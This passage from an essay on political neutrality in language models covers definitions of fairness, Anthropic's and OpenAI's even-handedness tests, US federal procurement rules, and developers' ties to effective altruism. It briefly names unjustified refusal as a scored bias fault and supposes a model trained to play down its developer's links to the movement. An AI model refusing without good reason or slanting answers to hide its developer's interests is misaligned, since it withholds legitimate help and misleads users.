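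| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of systems that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality has the fewest weaknesses. Formally, it requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the model's answer to the question x, and K and L are two different sets of information about the user. The formula concerns fairness between users, so a model that told everyone that effective altruism is a cult would satisfy it perfectly. Reflective neutrality would be worse for a disputed movement, because members would read praise and opponents would read attacks.

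Reasonable pluralism is closest to what most people would call a fair answer. Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political questions, and *Embracing Contradiction* summarizes the result for this technique as high fairness with a risk of overloading the reader. The technique can also lead to "both-sidesism", in which a weak view gains credibility by appearing beside a strong one. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, which is easier for factual questions, such as whether a charity's nets reduced malaria deaths, than for moral ones, such as what people owe to future generations.

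### What the developers measure

In November 2025 Anthropic announced rules and tests for political even-handedness. Its standing instructions to Claude were to use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions and be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test (Fortune, 2025). In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The Ideological Turing Test is the best official counterpart to recognizability, and it would work well for movements if real members judged the answers.

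OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. A model grades the answers for five faults:

1. Dismissing the user's viewpoint
2. Amplifying the slant of the user's question
3. Presenting political opinions as the model's own
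4. Covering one side when several legitimate views exist
5. Refusing to answer without good reason

The third and fourth faults closely match failures of attribution and proportion. The first two concern how the model treats the user, who may not belong to the group in question. On a scale where 1 is very biased, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions.

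OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT describes LessWrong. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers, and the evaluation excluded web search. Its topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting, so it could easily miss a slant about effective altruism. But the five-prompt design would adapt well. The most hostile prompt might be "Why do effective altruists use charity as a cover for fraud?" and the most admiring "Why do journalists smear the only people who give sensibly?"

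In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Objectivity remains the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A user who has spent weeks mocking effective altruists should therefore still get a fair description of them. Under the same revision, the model should also use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, which could lead it to slant the description toward that user's views.

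Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in practice. He contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Outsiders can test a rule more easily, but judgment may work better for small movements, which a rule about political parties might not cover. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

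### The US government's rules

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts or can readily see those judgments.

The word "intentionally" excludes slant that a model picks up by accident. If a model learned from web pages to call effective altruism a cult, nobody encoded that judgment on purpose. An agency could still object under the truthfulness requirement, but the objection would be difficult to support because calling a movement a cult is not a simple factual error.

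The order also fails some standards of fair description. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and defines it partly as "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Few advocates of diversity programmes would recognize their views in that definition. That December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies and restated the neutrality principle without the example.

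Under those instructions, every vendor has to supply documents about its model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for more, including results from bias tests that use pairs of politically opposed prompts, and features that make a model cite its sources. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) applied the rules to its purchasing in a letter that May. The instructions expire after two years unless the government extends them. Paired prompts and visible sources would help detect slant about a movement, but nothing requires a vendor to test for it.

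### When the developer has ties to the movement

A developer writes the rules for its model, chooses the example answers and decides which complaints to act on. If the developer has ties to a movement, users have reason to wonder whether those ties affect how the model describes that movement.

Anthropic is the clearest case. In a 2025 article in *Wired*, its president, Daniela Amodei, said she didn't identify with the terminology of effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but it was "not a theme of the organization".

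Many effective altruists thought these answers were evasive. They pointed out that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell and worked at Anthropic, and that her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. One Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but much less close than the movement's own organizations. The employee also thought *Wired*'s quotations were misleading in isolation.

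The critics' claims about the company's ties are well supported and easy to check. Their case about identity is weaker, since people may decide for themselves whether to call themselves effective altruists. Calling the term "outdated" is the hardest part to defend, because organizations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism still use it.

These ties could slant Claude in either direction. Sympathetic staff might make its answers too kind, while a company that wanted to distance itself from the movement might make them too cold, or train the model to play down the connection. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists. In the small test of May 2026, Claude's advice was no closer to the movement's advice than ChatGPT's or Gemini's was, but the test included no questions about Anthropic. A better test would be to ask several companies' models whether Anthropic has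 links to effective altruism and score the answers against a list of checkable facts.

The conflict also affects the movement's own accounts. Anthropic's co-founders have reportedly pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and one member of the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that shareholders sympathetic to the movement might hold $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another member argued that outsiders could reasonably discount what the movement says about AI companies. A model that relies on the movement's forums to describe Anthropic would therefore be using a source with an interest in the company, even if Anthropic had no influence over the answer.

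Other developers also have conflicts of interest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. That history could give OpenAI reasons to prefer an unflattering account of effective altruism. All the leading developers also have an interest in how legislators understand AI safety, because the resulting laws would apply to them.

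Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline discourages people with close ties to a subject from editing articles about it. A developer can't hand over the writing of its model's answers to outsiders, but it could let them choose the test questions and judge the results. It could also have the model disclose the developer's ties to a movement when they matter. A legislator who asks Claude whether to trust AI safety groups needs to hear about Anthropic's investors, but a student who asks what effective altruism means probably doesn't.
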